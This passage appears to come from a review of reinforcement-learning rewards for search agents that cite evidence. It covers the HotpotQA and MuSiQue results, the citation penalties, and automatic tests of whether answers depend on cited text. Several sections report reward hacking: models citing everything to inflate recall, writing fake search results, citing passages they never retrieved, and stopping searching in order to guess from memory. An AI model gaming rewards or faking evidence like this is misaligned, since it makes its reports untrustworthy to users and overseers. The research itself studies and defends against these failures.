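Other search agents are trained without evidence labels. *TRACE* (2026) trains on HotpotQA and rewards only the answer. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.2 to the reward if the evidence that the agent extracts contains the gold answer. In *R-Search* (2025), the agent summarizes its evidence. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), the reward depends on how well a model can answer from that summary. With the evidence step, exact match for one version of R-Search rose from 41.0 to 43.4 on HotpotQA, from 58.2 to 65.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and from 23.6 to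 25.8 on MuSiQue. Some of this gain may come from writing the summary rather than from the reward.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) tests a reward for retrieving the correct source on a related task, training a 4-billion-parameter model to recover missing citations. The reward made no detectable difference with 1,000 training examples, and with 350 it did worse than rewarding only the final choice.

### How models exploit an evidence reward

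If the reward depends only on recall, a model can earn it by citing everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected such a reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a different task, where a model was rewarded for writing criticisms that matched those of human reviewers. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote far too many criticisms, and its benchmark scores fell. After a switch to F1, which also counts precision, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism.

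*RecaLLM* (2026) rewards a model for quoting gold passages while it reasons, but reduces the reward when quotations become too frequent or too short. Han and colleagues trained their agent on recall without such penalties, and it made about three searches per question. Only 28% of the documents it retrieved for HotpotQA were gold, compared with about 40% for two agents that searched less. It rarely kept searching after it had found all the gold documents, perhaps because each attempt had a limited budget.

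A model can also write a fake search result, and a program that checks the whole text for evidence could count it as evidence. SEEDS therefore counts only text that the search tool inserted.

An agent may also cite a real passage that it never retrieved. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) tested for this weakness by editing the citations in recorded answers to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Its original reward scored the edited answer at least as highly as the unedited one in 4.3% of cases. A stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages reduced this to zero. A larger set of penalties, including one for citing passages outside the gold evidence, still failed in 1.7% of cases, because citing an unretrieved gold passage instead could remove one penalty and offset another.

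The larger set also penalised about a quarter of the answers that followed the basic rules on searching and citing. Most of these had cited passages outside the gold evidence, which the reward treated as the only valid evidence. The reward would therefore penalise an agent for finding the valid alternative in the Tysons example.

Citation precision was about 2 points higher after training with the stronger penalty, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy on MuSiQue. The penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, so it is hard to be confident that the penalty caused the improvement.

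### Answering from memory

The table compares the *Hi-Q* scores of OpenAI's models, answering without documents, with those Han and colleagues report for small Qwen models. All are exact match scores, but the samples and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Model, without documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 |
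| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4 | | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | | | 25.0 |

GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably remember more. These scores may reflect facts a model learned from Wikipedia, or test contamination, meaning that it saw the test questions with their answers during training. Contamination is plausible because HotpotQA has been public since 2018. Some correct answers are guesses, especially when a question names two options.

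Rewarding a model only for its answers can teach it to stop looking for evidence, which Han and colleagues call retrieval collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Tree-GRPO, an existing method that uses only answer rewards, and the model stopped searching entirely. It still scored 20.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A model a third of its size, trained the same way, scored 20.9, also without searching. A larger model should remember more facts, so the nearly equal scores suggest that both had mostly learned to guess from the form of the question.

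Larger agents may avoid the collapse, since Qwen2.5-7B made almost two searches per question after the same training. The problem also occurs outside trivia questions. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support agent trained to match human replies nearly stopped consulting its knowledge base and gave more unsupported answers. The remedy was a bonus of $0.2pq$, where $q$ is the share of relevant sections the agent retrieved and $p$ is the precision of its answer. With this bonus, the agent retrieved more of the relevant sections and gave unsupported answers somewhat less often.

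Evidence labels become more useful for testing as answer scores become less informative. On HotpotQA, an agent that never searched scored 12.9 exact match, while StepSearch scored 11.9 despite retrieving 40.3% of the gold documents. With the labels, evaluators can detect this difference in retrieval even though the answer scores are similar.

Han and colleagues reduced the influence of memory by testing agents on Antileak-m, a benchmark that asks about facts newer than the model's training data. The gain from evidence rewards there was 1.8 points, compared with an average of 3.5 across all six datasets. It should have been especially large on Antileak-m if the rewards helped mainly by making agents rely less on memory. The reward seems to have helped with finding evidence generally, with no sign of a special benefit for unfamiliar facts.

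### Testing whether the answer depends on the citations

Gold labels show whether a model cited the expected passages. Several automatic tests examine citations without them, but they don't all test whether the answer depends on the cited text:

| Source | Test | Could an answer from memory pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Did the agent retrieve the passages it cites? | Yes, if it also ran a search |
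| *DR Tulu* | Does another model think the passages support each claim? | Yes, if the claim is true and the passages are relevant |
| Gao and Marttinen | Does removing a passage make the gold answer less likely for another model? | Yes, because the test uses a different model |
| *Proof-of-Use* | Does corrupting a passage make the agent less confident that it was helpful? | Less easily, but the test concerns helpfulness and not the answer itself |

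*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for long research reports that measures whether a reader could verify them. A judge model gives a claim 1 point if its citations fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation scores 1 only if the judge decides it doesn't need one.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) comes closer to measuring dependence on evidence. At each step, the agent judges, yes or no, whether the evidence it cites is helpful. The training program then corrupts that evidence and measures how the probability of a "yes" changes. An agent that relies on the text should become less confident, and it earns a reward for doing so. A separate judge checks whether the final answer agrees with the citations. But an agent could learn to notice corrupted text and still answer from memory.

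A more direct test is to replace a name such as "Malfunkshun" throughout the text and have the agent answer again. Each test requires at least one more answer, which adds up when training involves tens of thousands of attempts.
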